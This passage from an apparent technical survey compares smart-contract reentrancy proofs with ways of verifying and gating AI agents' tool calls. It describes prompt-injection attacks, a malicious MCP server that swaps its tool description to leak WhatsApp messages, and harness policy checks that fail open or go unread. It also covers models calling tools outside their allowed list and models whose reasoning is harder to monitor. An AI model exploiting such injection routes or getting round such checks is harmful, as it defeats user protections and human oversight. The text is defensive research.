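| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six cases are enough to show that the idea can work, but too few to estimate how often it would. The researchers also supplied a suitable policy for each case, and a real system would need another way to get one.

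The prototype handles tools in Rust, whose strict rules make this analysis easier than it would be in Python or JavaScript. It cannot analyze what happens inside the shell commands, databases or web services a tool uses, so it can miss re-entry. If a tool calls a language model on another server, for example, the synopsis would show a network effect but not that the model's reply can trigger another tool call. If the client blocks a call late in a task, the effects of earlier calls remain. Adam and colleagues suggest grouping calls into transactions that succeed or fail together, as Ethereum already does, but leave this for future work.

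An analyst can't tell how an agent will combine its tools from the tools' code alone. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool blocks dangerous commands, but it doesn't inspect the contents of a file that a command runs. Neither tool calls the other, so the dangerous combination doesn't appear in the source code. The model or the user creates it by calling one tool after the other.

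Their system, SCAN-MCP, extracts the relevant code for each tool and uses a language model to suggest how one tool's output might affect another. Ordinary software then filters the suggestions. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports from 10,121 MCP servers, and 31% of them involved a chain of tools. The researchers reproduced 124 of the 150 reports they tested by hand, including 19 of the 20 that involved chains. This is a good rate for finding bugs, but the system doesn't examine links that the language model fails to suggest. Contract analysers such as eThor avoid guessing by assuming that outsiders can call any public function in any order.

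### Plans that the model writes

An agent without a fixed workflow can still write a plan before it acts. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its plan in a small language with steps, branches and tool calls. The plan is then checked with Dafny, the verifier that Grossman and colleagues used on the DAO contract.

Soteria needs a description of each tool that states what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. It carries a condition $\Sigma$ through the plan that covers every situation possible at each step. If the plan takes a branch with condition $g$ and calls a tool that guarantees $Q$, the condition becomes

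$$\Sigma' = \Sigma \wedge g \wedge Q$$

This resembles the path conditions of symbolic execution, except that Soteria joins the conditions with "or" where branches meet. Dafny then checks that the plan satisfies every tool's requirements, can't get stuck and obeys the organisation's policies. One airline policy says that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't already flown:

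$$\forall c : Cancel \;\; \exists c' : NoFlown. \quad c' \prec c \,\wedge\, c'.id = c.id \,\wedge\, c'.result = true$$

This formula requires a successful check $c'$ on the same reservation before every cancellation $c$. Agentproof's graph cannot express this requirement because it contains no arguments or results. However, one successful check satisfies the formula for any number of later cancellations of that reservation. A rule that each approval is valid for only one refund would need a different formula. People also have to confirm that the formulas match the original prose policies, which took the researchers a few hours for each of three benchmarks.

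The agents broke no formula in any of the 207 test tasks, but the proofs account for only a small part of that result. On 50 airline tasks, verifying the plans lowered the number of violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Some plans fail verification, and the model that carries out a plan can depart from it. Violations fell to zero only when a monitor also checked each call during the run. Because the monitor blocks any call that would break a formula, a perfect score on those formulas is expected.

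Soteria's proofs assume that the tool descriptions are correct, and they don't allow loops in the plan. They also treat each tool call as one step, so the plan can't represent a refund requested from inside another refund.

### Code that the model writes

In *LACUNA*, the model writes ordinary Scala code, and the compiler checks each piece before it runs. The surrounding program specifies the type of the result, such as a whole number. The compiler treats the model's code as if a programmer had written it at that point in the program, so the code can use only the variables and tools available there. If the code doesn't compile, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

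Suppose a balance is 100 and the task is to subtract 50 and return the new number. The model writes code that subtracts 50 but returns a sentence instead of the number. The compiler rejects all of the code before it runs, so the balance is still 100. An agent that ran the code line by line would have changed the balance before reaching the mistake. Ethereum gets a similar result by undoing failed calls. LACUNA's guarantee covers only code that the compiler rejects, so if accepted code makes a payment and then fails, the payment is not undone.

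An optional feature called capture checking also tracks which files, network connections and other resources a piece of code can use. The developers tested it on simulated tasks in which malicious text tries to misdirect the agent. Attacks succeeded in 7 of 949 attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini-high. Code can still misuse a resource that its task needs.

LACUNA's checks came with a lower success rate on customer-service tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA solved 76% of them, while an ordinary tool-calling agent solved 90%. The paper calls this "on par", which understates the gap.

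The compiler proves that code has the right type and stays within its permissions, but the code can still do the wrong thing. If the shop's refund tool accepts an order number and an amount, code that calls it without checking for an approval will compile. The compiler also doesn't limit how deeply agent calls nest. For contracts, checking one level of callbacks could be enough because the set of functions was fixed, but each nested agent in LACUNA can add code that did not exist when the outer call began.

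### How far the contract methods have spread

Compared with bytecode analysis, each of these methods sees less of the program or proves something different about it:

| Method | What it analyses | Where its picture can be wrong | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| eThor | A contract's complete bytecode | The model of the EVM | A re-entered contract makes no further calls |
| Agentproof, deletion test | A workflow graph | Misread steps, or events inside a step | A human step comes before the tool on every path |
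| APSIS | A graph with details of inputs and shared data | Misread steps or details | No known bug pattern matches |
| Adam and colleagues | A tool's Rust code | Shell commands and web services | The policy allows each effect, or a sandbox checks it |
| Soteria | One plan | Tool descriptions, or a model that leaves the plan | The plan obeys the formulas |
| *LACUNA* | Each piece of code the model writes | Features that bypass the type system, unless the developer disables them | The code has the right type and uses only permitted resources |

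None of the agent methods compares nested calls with separate ones. As of early December 2026, no published tool appears to check whether an agent's tools are ECF, or to symbolically execute the code of a whole chain of tools. Soteria comes closest, but it reasons symbolically about a plan and proves ordering. Pan's post on tianpan.co seems to be the only source that uses the word "reentrancy" for agents' tools, and its remedies work during a run. Ressi and colleagues work in the opposite direction, using language models to look for reentrancy in contracts.

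The wider field is also young. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. They found no single approach that was sound and complete, worked at scale, captured what people meant by their requirements and left the agent as useful as before.

An ECF check would need to know what each tool reads and writes before and after every point where another call can arrive. The Brown analysis is the closest source of this information, but a synopsis records only that a tool can write to a file or the network, not whether the tool marks an approval as used before or after it pays.

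## What changes when a language model chooses the next call

A complete record of what each tool reads and writes would still not make an agent as easy to reason about as a contract. The contract proofs rely on several facts about Ethereum, and an agent usually has something weaker in place of each one:

| What holds for contracts | What the proofs use it for | What agents have instead |
|---|---|---|
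| Bytecode fixes the possible next steps | Listing every point where a callback can start | A model that picks the next call from text |
| State sits in storage slots | Comparing nested calls with separate ones | Databases, plus a conversation in ordinary language |
| The property is a formula | Giving the solver something to check | Rules in prose |
| The machine undoes failed calls | Clearing a credit before paying it | Actions that may be permanent |
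| One call runs at a time | Ignoring interference except at outgoing calls | Tool calls that may run in parallel |
| The code is public | Analysing the program that will run | Tools on other people's servers |
| Released code rarely changes | Keeping a proof valid | Tools that can appear or change during use |

### Who picks the next step

A contract's bytecode contains every branch a run can take and every outgoing call, and both eThor and the static ECF tool depend on that. An agent's harness is also code, so an analyst who has it can find the places where it calls a model. Working out what happens after the model replies is harder. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 such places in 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex and Gemini CLI. It divided the replies into 917 outputs and traced where each went. About 48% could decide which operation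 ran next, or ran as code themselves. Of these, 40% were newly written free text, and 73% went only to the program or to other models, so no person saw them before they took effect.

STORM, a system that writes research articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate. The prompt requests "Yes." or a "No" with a reason, but the code checks only whether the reply starts with "No". The code therefore approves the topic if the model replies with a lower-case "no" or refuses to answer.

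Outsiders can also supply text that shapes a reply. A web page or a customer's message may contain instructions, and the model may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A contract's caller can send any data too, but an analyst can work out from the bytecode what that data can do, whereas nobody has a list of which sentences make a model request which calls.

Gas limits the length of every run on Ethereum, but when an agent's run ends can depend on the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the open-source project bisheng, whose code calls a model, adds any web-search request to the conversation and repeats this for as long as the model requests more tools. The code has a `break` statement, but it exits only an inner loop. The team's analyser, IAL-Scan, builds a graph of such feedback paths, including tools that re-enter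 an agent, and checks whether some limit covers the whole path. It reported 74 unbounded loops in 6,549 projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand. Few of the reports were false alarms, but these figures don't show how many loops IAL-Scan missed.

### The model as an unknown caller

However, contract analyses have never depended on knowing who will call a contract. eThor lets an attacker call any public function in any order, and the ECF tool assumes that any function may be the target of a callback. An analyst can treat a language model as the same kind of unknown caller. The harness and its tools take the place of the contract, the tool definitions take the place of its public functions, and the model may request anything whenever it gets a turn. If no series of requests can break the property, it holds for every model and every text the model might read.

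In the shop, this assumption immediately exposes the double refund. The second agent runs before the first refund is finished, so in the analysis it can request the same refund, and the shop pays twice. The analyst doesn't have to guess whether any customer's message would cause a model to do this.

Tests with a real model can miss such faults. Weng and colleagues found that in Khoj, a personal assistant, the code that runs tool calls could skip the authorisation check. They tried ten times to get a model to exploit this, but each time it refused, ignored the injected request or replied in the wrong format. Another model running with the same code might have complied.

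However, the assumption is safe only if the harness limits the model to the tools the analyst has listed. A contract's bytecode enforces such a limit, since a caller cannot invoke a function the contract doesn't contain. Harnesses are often less strict. Weng and colleagues found 138 places, across 28 of the 40 systems, where the code didn't properly check that a proposed action was one of those offered. The coding agent Goose accepted the names of tools it had not offered. In JARVIS, a model chose a tool outside its list in all five test runs. Without any attacker involved, the model had made up an identifier that happened to exist in the full catalogue.

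The proof would also cover only the harness and its tools. It could show that every refund uses up its own approval, but not that the model requested the right refund. This limit matters more for agents than for contracts. Ethereum gives a contract the caller's address, so a well-written withdrawal function lets a stranger withdraw only the stranger's own credit, but a model's requests carry the harness's authority whether the user or a web page prompted them.

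Requiring a proof may also rule out useful behaviour. About half of the ECF tool's false warnings came from assuming that harmless contracts might call back. An analyst who assumed that every model might misuse its access would get similar false warnings about tools whose models never do.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured a related drawback of a gate that checks each tool call during the run. The gate also treats the model as untrusted, though it doesn't prove anything about callbacks. Its decisions are based on tool results and the user's own messages, not on the model's assertions. One rule allows a message or booking only if the user named the recipient or venue. A payment can go to a payee the user named or one in the account's history. The researchers tested the gate on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, including the malicious instructions that Lilienthal and Hong had left out.

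| Tasks | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Harmless tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

A typical Slack task is to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to fetch a link that the user never named. Many attacks try to make it do the same thing, so the rule blocks both. Banking tasks usually involve a payee the user has named or paid before, so the rule seldom gets in the way. The loss on Slack is clear, but the losses on banking and travel are small enough to be chance. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own. Several clauses for the three groups other than Slack name what the attacks there target, so the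 attack figures may make the defence look better than it is.

The gate also correctly allowed some harmful payments in the banking runs. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made an injected payment to someone already in the account's history, which the policy permits. The benchmark did not count these as successful attacks because the money never reached the attacker.

### Reading the program inside the model

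An analyst could study the model itself instead of assuming that it might make any call. Its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, normally stay fixed during a run, as a contract's bytecode does. If researchers could read the weights as a program, they might be able to prove that no text leads the model to make a particular call.

Nobody can do this for a current model, and leading teams have moved away from trying. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

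A network packs many features into a limited number of connections, so its weights can strongly link two components that never act together in practice. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports that many links in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone who read those links as steps of a program would follow paths that the model may never take. To study the problem closely, Turner and colleagues trained a single-layer model, far smaller than any model that runs a commercial agent.

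A model's written reasoning is easier to read, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants better monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Such a monitor might catch a bad decision in a run it observes, but that falls short of a proof, which has to cover runs nobody has observed yet.

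### State that is partly text

The ECF methods compare states, which is simple for a contract because its state is just the contents of its storage. Some of an agent's state is as easy to compare, such as the shop's database of approvals and payments. But the conversation is also state, because the model reads it before choosing each call. If the line "refund of $80 sent" is missing from the conversation, the database stays the same, but the model may request the refund again.

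The test on reads and writes is almost useless for such a conversation. Suppose that an outer agent and the agent it calls share a conversation $C$. Every model step $t$ reads the conversation and adds to it:

$$C \in R(t) \cap W(t)$$

No two of these steps can change places. If the outer agent's model runs both before and after the callback, the inner steps can't move before the first run or after the second, so the test reports a violation even if the inner agent only corrects spelling.

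Separate conversations avoid most of this, and many frameworks give each sub-agent its own. There are also security reasons to separate them. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency, warns that long-lived or overlapping contexts can leak or mix information between tasks.

Treating the model as an unknown caller also removes much of the problem, since the analysis then assumes the model could make any request, whatever the conversation contains. But this works only if the authorisation check doesn't depend on the conversation. If the harness searches the conversation for the user's "yes", the analyst must include at least that part of the text in the state.

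### Hidden cycles

A contract does the same thing whenever it receives the same call with the same storage and environment. An agent, however, can return to the same situation without repeating a call exactly. In the shop, it might search for "the lamp order" and later for "Tuesday's purchase", and get the same record both times. Pan calls these hidden cycles in a post on tianpan.co, but expects a search for exact repeats to catch most cycles in practice.

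In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to find unproductive cycles in recorded runs. They built a stock-market assistant with a supervisor, a search agent and a stock agent. They ran it on 525 questions with each of three versions of the instructions, for a total of 1,575 runs. They labelled 57 of these as bad cycles because the agent either hit its step limit or kept regenerating information it already had.

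One method looks for sequences of operations that recur unusually often. If $w(S)$ is the number of times a sequence $S$ appears, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these counts, the method flags a run that contains a sequence with

$$w(S) > \mu + k\sigma$$

where the researchers choose $k$. Another method turns each output into a list of numbers, $v_i$, that represents its meaning. It flags two outputs from the same parent step if the angle between their lists is small enough:

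$$\frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert \, \lVert v_j \rVert} > \phi$$

The combined method applies the second test only to runs that the first has flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often one step starts another | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Find repeated sequences | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Find similar outputs | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Find repeated sequences, then similar outputs | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

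The paper's abstract compares the combined score of 0.72 with 0.08 for structure alone, but omits the better structural method. Checking for repeated sequences alone found 88% of the bad cycles, so Pan is partly right, but 70% of the warnings were false. The combined method found about 49 of the 57 bad cycles and raised about 30 false alarms. It would probably do worse on new data, because the researchers report the thresholds that scored best on these same runs. The similarity test also worked poorly on tables of share prices, which looked alike even for companies whose prices had moved quite differently.

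These methods are meant to find wasted work and would be poor at catching the shop's double refund. George and colleagues call one of their representations a "call stack", but it lists calls in the order they started and doesn't show which were still unfinished. Two refunds would appear one after the other, and a single repeat may not be unusual enough to trigger a warning.

Analysing the source code in advance doesn't solve the problem either. Hou and colleagues exclude cases where an agent keeps working without making substantive progress, because they can't infer this from the code.

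### Turning prose rules into checks

Researchers have written general formulas for reentrancy in contracts, such as single-entrancy and ECF, but an organisation's rules for an agent often exist only as a policy document for staff. In *Soteria*, people had to confirm that the formulas matched such a document. NOMOS automates more of this work.

NOMOS splits the policy into clauses. A language model then proposes rules for each clause, choosing conditions from a fixed vocabulary that a person has prepared. Each rule blocks certain tools either while a condition holds or until it holds. The model does this five times. Ordinary code checks each proposed rule against the list of tools and their arguments, and NOMOS then keeps the rules that a majority of the attempts produced.

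These checks are necessary because a gate enforces a faulty rule exactly as written. A retail policy required the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that look up a user by e-mail address or by name and postcode. Users can log in only through those two tools, so the agent could never have called any tool under this rule.

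NOMOS repaired the rule with a simple operation on sets. Let $T$ be the tools that the rule blocks, and let $E$ be the tools that can satisfy its condition. The repaired rule blocks only

$$T \setminus E$$

which leaves out the two login tools. In all, the checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer:

| Fault in the candidate rule | Airline | Retail |
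|---|---|---|
| Blocks a tool that would satisfy the rule's own condition | 0 | 4 |
| Requires the user's confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| Depends on an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Sets a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to all tools and can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

After the vote, which also merged duplicates, 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the retailer.

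The checks examine one rule at a time, apart from a test for contradictory conditions on the same tool. Yu and colleagues show that two rules can each pass and still deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. The checks also can't detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. One telecom policy said to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time to send one. The researchers caught the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

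Sometimes a policy's wording is ambiguous, and a theorem prover can't determine which reading was intended. The airline's policy requires the user's explicit confirmation before the agent changes a booking, but it's debatable whether one "yes" can cover several changes. If every change needs its own "yes", 66.3% of an unprotected agent's changes broke the rules that Yu and colleagues had encoded. If one "yes" can cover an announced group of changes, the figure is 36.8%.

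With the gate, the rate was 2.6% under both readings. The agent made 116 changes instead of 353 but completed more tasks, so the gate did not work merely by stopping activity. In retail, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% under the stricter reading. Of the 40 that remained, 21 broke two clauses that NOMOS had produced no rule for. Even a perfect proof that the gate enforced its five rules would not have covered those clauses. The compiler and the gate are proprietary, so outsiders can inspect the rules but can't reproduce how NOMOS derived them.

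### Having a check and having the right one

Weng and colleagues also studied whether the code around a model call enforces the requirements it should. Reading the code can't answer this, because it doesn't show which checks are missing. They therefore used four AI agents. The first described the purpose of each model call. The second, which did not see the code, used that description to work out which requirements the call had to meet. The third listed the checks in the code, and the fourth compared them with the requirements. Three of the researchers reviewed the work.

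In 82% of the places, the code checked something both before and after the model call. Only 5.3% met all their requirements, and the median place met a third. Programs often checked a reply's form but not whether its content was acceptable.

The 5.3% figure makes the systems look more dangerous than they are, because a place fails if it misses even one requirement, including one that only concerns the quality of a summary. The researchers found 1,697 gaps and set aside 83% of them as no security threat. Often the gap arose before the model had replied, or another check stopped the bad value. Among the rest, they identified 60 exploitable mechanisms and got 38 to work in tests. Small code changes stopped the original attack in all 38 cases, and 23 of those fixes have no known bypass.

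Two of the faults matter for proving the ordering property. Gemini CLI has an optional policy check in which a model decides whether a tool call may go ahead. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code allows the call. Two later safeguards would block the call if the check reported an error, but they never take effect because the check turns its errors into approvals.

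In Skyvern, which operates a web browser, the policy check denied a click in every test run, but the code that performed the click never read the decision. Because the check comes before the click, the program could pass a test that examines only their order, such as Agentproof's deletion test.

### Undoing, waiting and staying the same

A contract can safely clear a credit before paying because the EVM restores the credit if the payment fails. NOMOS handles confirmations in a similar order and uses up the user's "yes" when it admits a call. This would also stop the shop's double refund, as long as the second agent's requests went through the same gate.

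NOMOS uses up a user's confirmation even if the confirmed call fails. In one airline run, the user confirmed a booking, but the booking tool rejected it because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the gate blocked the call because the confirmation had already been used, and the agent transferred the user to a human. Yu and colleagues defend this rule because an agent that retries on its own may do something the user didn't approve.

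Restoring the approval automatically would also be risky because, if a payment service doesn't answer, the harness can't tell whether the money has moved. Restoring the approval could lead to a second payment, but leaving it used up could deny the customer a refund. Programmers often handle this by making a call idempotent, so repeating it has no further effect. The NSA points out that MCP doesn't enforce idempotency, and that developers may implement it badly or forget it. Its guide recommends expiry times and protection against repeated messages, but doesn't discuss how to undo an action.

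Ethereum's practice of running one call at a time is easier to reproduce, but developers have to build it into the harness. Suppose a model requests the same refund twice in one reply and the harness runs both requests in parallel. Both may check the approval before either marks it as used, in which case the shop pays twice. Neither call runs inside the other, so a proof of the nesting property would not rule this out.

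The remaining assumptions concern the tools. An agent that uses MCP can start calling new tools during a run, and the NSA warns that a server can often change its behavior after the user has approved it, without requesting approval again. In one demonstration, researchers connected a client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server first presented a harmless tool description, then replaced it with one that led the client to reveal WhatsApp messages. The attack required no change to the trusted server's code. Some systems also look up a tool by name in several places and can load an attacker's tool instead of the intended one.

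Any of these changes can invalidate a proof even if the harness stays the same. The nearest equivalent on Ethereum is a contract that uses `DELEGATECALL` to run code from an address that the contract's owner can change. eThor's soundness proof excludes contracts with that instruction.

The NSA recommends running servers locally where possible, keeping an inventory of tools and their versions, and being cautious about tools of unverified origin that an agent discovers by itself. A company that ran every tool itself, fixed the versions and allowed one call at a time would have a stable program to analyse, but it still couldn't recall an e-mail or a payment that had already left its systems.

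## Types and locks that block re-entry

The harness has to refuse a harmful call before it runs, because some actions can't be undone. A lock can do this, but GMX's lock covered one contract and the attacker called another. In *Type-Confusion Security*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) attach the protection to levels of trust instead of single contracts. They name smart contracts and MCP systems as settings for this protection, because in both, trusted code calls functions that other people wrote and may have described falsely.

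### Two labels for every function

An information-flow label records how much a program trusts a piece of data or code. The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and one rule: untrusted information must not influence trusted information. A program breaks this rule if it copies an untrusted value into a trusted variable, or uses an untrusted value to decide whether that variable changes. A compiler can check the rule before the program runs.

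Applied strictly, the rule would make most services useless, because a customer's request is untrusted but still has to change the service's records. Programmers therefore let certain functions accept untrusted calls and act on trusted records. Operating systems similarly let ordinary applications request changes to protected data.

Ren and colleagues give each function one label for who may call it and another for what its effects can reach, including the effects of any functions it calls. Their main example is an exchange that swaps one token for another:

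```
exchange.swap(order, receiver):
    debit, credit = oracle.quote(order)   # look up the rate
    receiver(debit)                       # collect the customer's payment
    exchange.pay(credit)                  # pay the customer
```

The customer supplies `receiver`, which should be a function that pays the exchange. The labels are:

| Function | Who may call it | What it may affect |
|---|---|---|
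| `exchange.pay` | Trusted code only | Trusted records |
| `exchange.swap` | Anyone | Trusted records |
| `receiver` | Anyone | Untrusted records only |

### When the exchange pays instead of collecting

In the confused-deputy attack, the attacker passes `exchange.pay` as the `receiver`. When the exchange reaches the line that should collect a payment, it calls its own payment function and sends the attacker money. It then pays the attacker again on the next line.

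The compiler would reject this attack because a `receiver` has to be a function that anyone may call, and only trusted code may call `exchange.pay`. But the attacker doesn't have to use that compiler, so the exchange needs to make the same check at run time.

Ren and colleagues put the check at the point where `swap` calls `receiver`. At the start of `swap`, the exchange would have to rely on the attacker for the labels of the function it has just received. When `swap` calls `receiver`, it marks the call as untrusted because an untrusted customer chose the function. `exchange.pay` accepts only trusted calls, so it rejects this one. The exchange owns both the calling function and the called one, so the attacker can't pass false labels to either.

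### When the exchange is called again too soon

For the reentrancy attack, the attacker writes a function, `reenter`, and passes it as the `receiver`. Instead of paying, `reenter` calls `swap` again while the first swap is unfinished, and keeps doing so until the exchange rate has moved far enough in the attacker's favour. The exchange's code relies on the rate staying the same between looking it up and paying the customer.

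The second label prevents this if the attacker obeys the types. `reenter` calls `swap`, which changes trusted records, so `reenter` affects trusted records too and can't serve as a `receiver`. But a dishonest attacker can declare that `reenter` affects nothing trusted, and the exchange can't inspect the code to check the claim.

At run time, a lock replaces this rule. When a trusted function starts, it locks its level of control until it returns. While the lock is held, any call from untrusted code into that level fails. The attacker's function still runs, but its first call to `swap` aborts everything. Trusted functions can still call each other, so `swap` can look up rates and make payments.

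The two run-time checks fit into one condition. Let $pc$ be the trust level of a call, $pc_{ex}$ the level that the called function requires, $q$ the owner of that function, and $L$ the owner of any trusted function that hasn't finished. The call may go ahead only if

$$pc \sqsubseteq pc_{ex} \;\wedge\; \forall L: \; pc \sqsubseteq q \sqcup L$$

Here $a \sqsubseteq b$ means that $a$ is at least as trusted as $b$. With two levels, $q \sqcup L$ is the less trusted of $q$ and $L$. The first part stops the confused deputy, and the second part is the lock. If $q$ and $L$ are both T, then $q \sqcup L$ is T, and a call at level U fails.

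### Why lying doesn't help the attacker

Ren and colleagues call it type confusion when a value doesn't behave as its declared type requires. The two attacks falsify the two labels. A third attack misuses ordinary types. Suppose the exchange validates each order and, if validation fails, calls an error handler that is supposed never to return. If an attacker supplies a handler that does return, the exchange continues and carries out the invalid order.

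Their main theorem compares two worlds. In the ideal one, everybody obeys the types and there are no run-time checks. In the real one, the attacker can be any machine at all and can send any value, but honest code performs the checks. For every honest program $P$ that passes the type checker, and every real attacker $A^R$, some type-obeying attacker $A^I$ produces exactly the same observable behaviour:

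$$\forall P \;\; \forall A^R \;\; \exists A^I : \quad [\![P, A^R, checks]\!] = [\![P, A^I]\!]$$

So an attacker who lies about types gains nothing over one who obeys them. A programmer can consider only attackers who obey the types, and whatever the type system guarantees against them also holds against attackers who lie. Freedom from confused-deputy and reentrancy attacks, as the paper defines them, follows as a special case.

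The theorem also runs the other way, in that everything a truthful attacker could do in the ideal world remains possible in the real one. This direction matters because a system that refused every call would otherwise look perfectly secure. The researchers proved all of it in Lean, a proof checker, with no steps left open. (The coding agents Codex and Claude Code helped to write the Lean proofs, and the researchers designed their structure and audited the result.)

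### What the theorem takes for granted

Some of the assumptions are easy to satisfy. A called function receives only the caller's identity and the arguments. Anyone can try to call any function. The system doesn't have to police the attacker's code, because only honest code performs the checks.

Other assumptions are harder to meet for an AI agent. The trusted code has to pass the type checker, and its labels have to be right. If the shop labelled its refund function as open to anyone, the checks would let anyone call it. The model also has a single stack of unfinished calls, so it doesn't cover a harness that runs two refunds in parallel. It covers only who can influence what, not secrecy, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still leak a customer's address.

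The lock's condition refers to every unfinished trusted function, including functions with different owners. In the formal model, these are all on a shared stack. Separate services have no such stack, so in practice they would have to keep a common record of each service's unfinished trusted functions.

### How far the paper goes with MCP

MCP appears in the abstract and the introduction, but the only detailed treatment is one example in an appendix, with a short program and a paragraph of explanation. The paper reports no implementation for MCP and no test on a real server. The example is still worth a close look, because it is almost exactly the shop's double refund:

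```
runApproved(approval, sendToChat, onReject):
    if approval is used: onReject(approval)
    action = approvedAction(approval)
    result = tools.execute(action)
    receipt = sendToChat(result)          # outside code runs here
    mark approval as used
    return receipt
```

The host carries out an action the user has approved, then passes the result to a callback that delivers it to the conversation. Ren and colleagues argue that such callbacks often come from third-party libraries, and that there is no standard way to state what they may do. As in the shop, a malicious callback could call `runApproved` again before the host has marked the approval as used. Somebody could also pass the privileged tool executor as the callback, turning a tool's output into an action nobody had approved. The lock stops the first attack, and the check on who may call stops the second.

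Even with the lock, an approval could be used twice. A refused call aborts the whole run before the host marks the approval as used. Unlike the EVM, an MCP host usually can't undo the tool's action, so the action would stand and a later, separate request could use the same approval again. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because an attacker who obeys the types can also abort inside the callback. The host would avoid the problem by marking the approval as used before running the tool, much as NOMOS uses up a confirmation when it admits a call.

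Labels are also coarse when applied to a language model. Under the basic rule, once a model has read an untrusted message, everything it produces is untrusted, including the requests its user wanted, so the lock applies to all its requests. While the shop's refund tool waited for the second agent to draft a notice, that agent couldn't call any trusted tool, even one that only looks up the customer's name. The shop could label the look-up tool untrusted, but then its answers would count as untrusted too.

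### Where the lock came from

The lock goes back to *Compositional Security for Reentrant Applications* (Cecchetti, Yao and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines a run as reentrant if a trusted computation calls an untrusted one, which then leads to another trusted computation before the first has finished. The two trusted computations may belong to different contracts, so the definition covers the GMX theft, where OrderBook and the vault both belonged to GMX.

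Their example of contracts that fail only in combination comes from Uniswap, an exchange that sets its rate by keeping the product of its two token holdings constant. Suppose the exchange holds 6 X tokens and 6 Y tokens, and an attacker sells it 6 X. The token contract moves the X and then notifies the attacker, who uses the notification to sell 6 more X.

| Step | Exchange's X | Exchange's Y |
|---|---|---|
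| Outer sale sets a price of 3 Y, from a product of 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Token moves 6 X and notifies the attacker | 12 | 6 |
| Inner sale sets a price of 2 Y, from a product of 72 | 12 | 6 |
| Inner sale finishes | 18 | 4 |
| Outer sale resumes and pays 3 Y | 18 | 1 |

Two separate sales would have left the exchange with 2 Y, so the attacker has gained one. Each contract looks safe by itself. The token contract even updates its records before it notifies anybody, as the Solidity manual recommends. The flaw is that the exchange relies on a transfer finishing without giving an attacker control. Auditors found it in January 2019, and in April 2020 attackers used it to steal tokens worth $25 million.

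Cecchetti and colleagues describe two repairs, and their type system can check either. The exchange can accept only tokens whose developers promise not to call untrusted code, which adds no runtime overhead but depends on the developers keeping that promise. Alternatively, the exchange can take a lock before the transfer and release it afterwards, which works with any token.

The 2021 type system allows re-entry during a function's last call, since a complete ban would rule out some safe and useful calls. For example, Town Crier, a service that delivers outside data such as share prices to contracts, hands over each answer through a callback. A user who has asked several sources for the same price may want to cancel the remaining requests once enough answers have arrived, which means calling Town Crier during the callback. This is safe because Town Crier updates the request's status first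 and makes the callback its last step. Anything the user does then has the same effect as a separate call made afterwards. This also explains why the rule of updating records before calling out works so well.

The run-time check in the newer paper has no such exception. A trusted function counts as unfinished until it returns, so the lock would block the Town Crier user's cancellation, as well as a second client's attempt to withdraw through the repaired `withdrawAll` during someone else's payment. This strictness brings a benefit, since Ren and colleagues say the earlier systems relied on a runtime that also governs the attacker and theirs doesn't.

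*A Language for Smart Contracts with Secure Control Flow (Technical Report)* (2024) introduces SCIF, a smart-contract language built on these ideas. SCIF compiles to Solidity and has protections against confused deputies and reentrancy. Ren and colleagues say it addresses these attacks only partially and lacks formal guarantees.

### A lock that several contracts share

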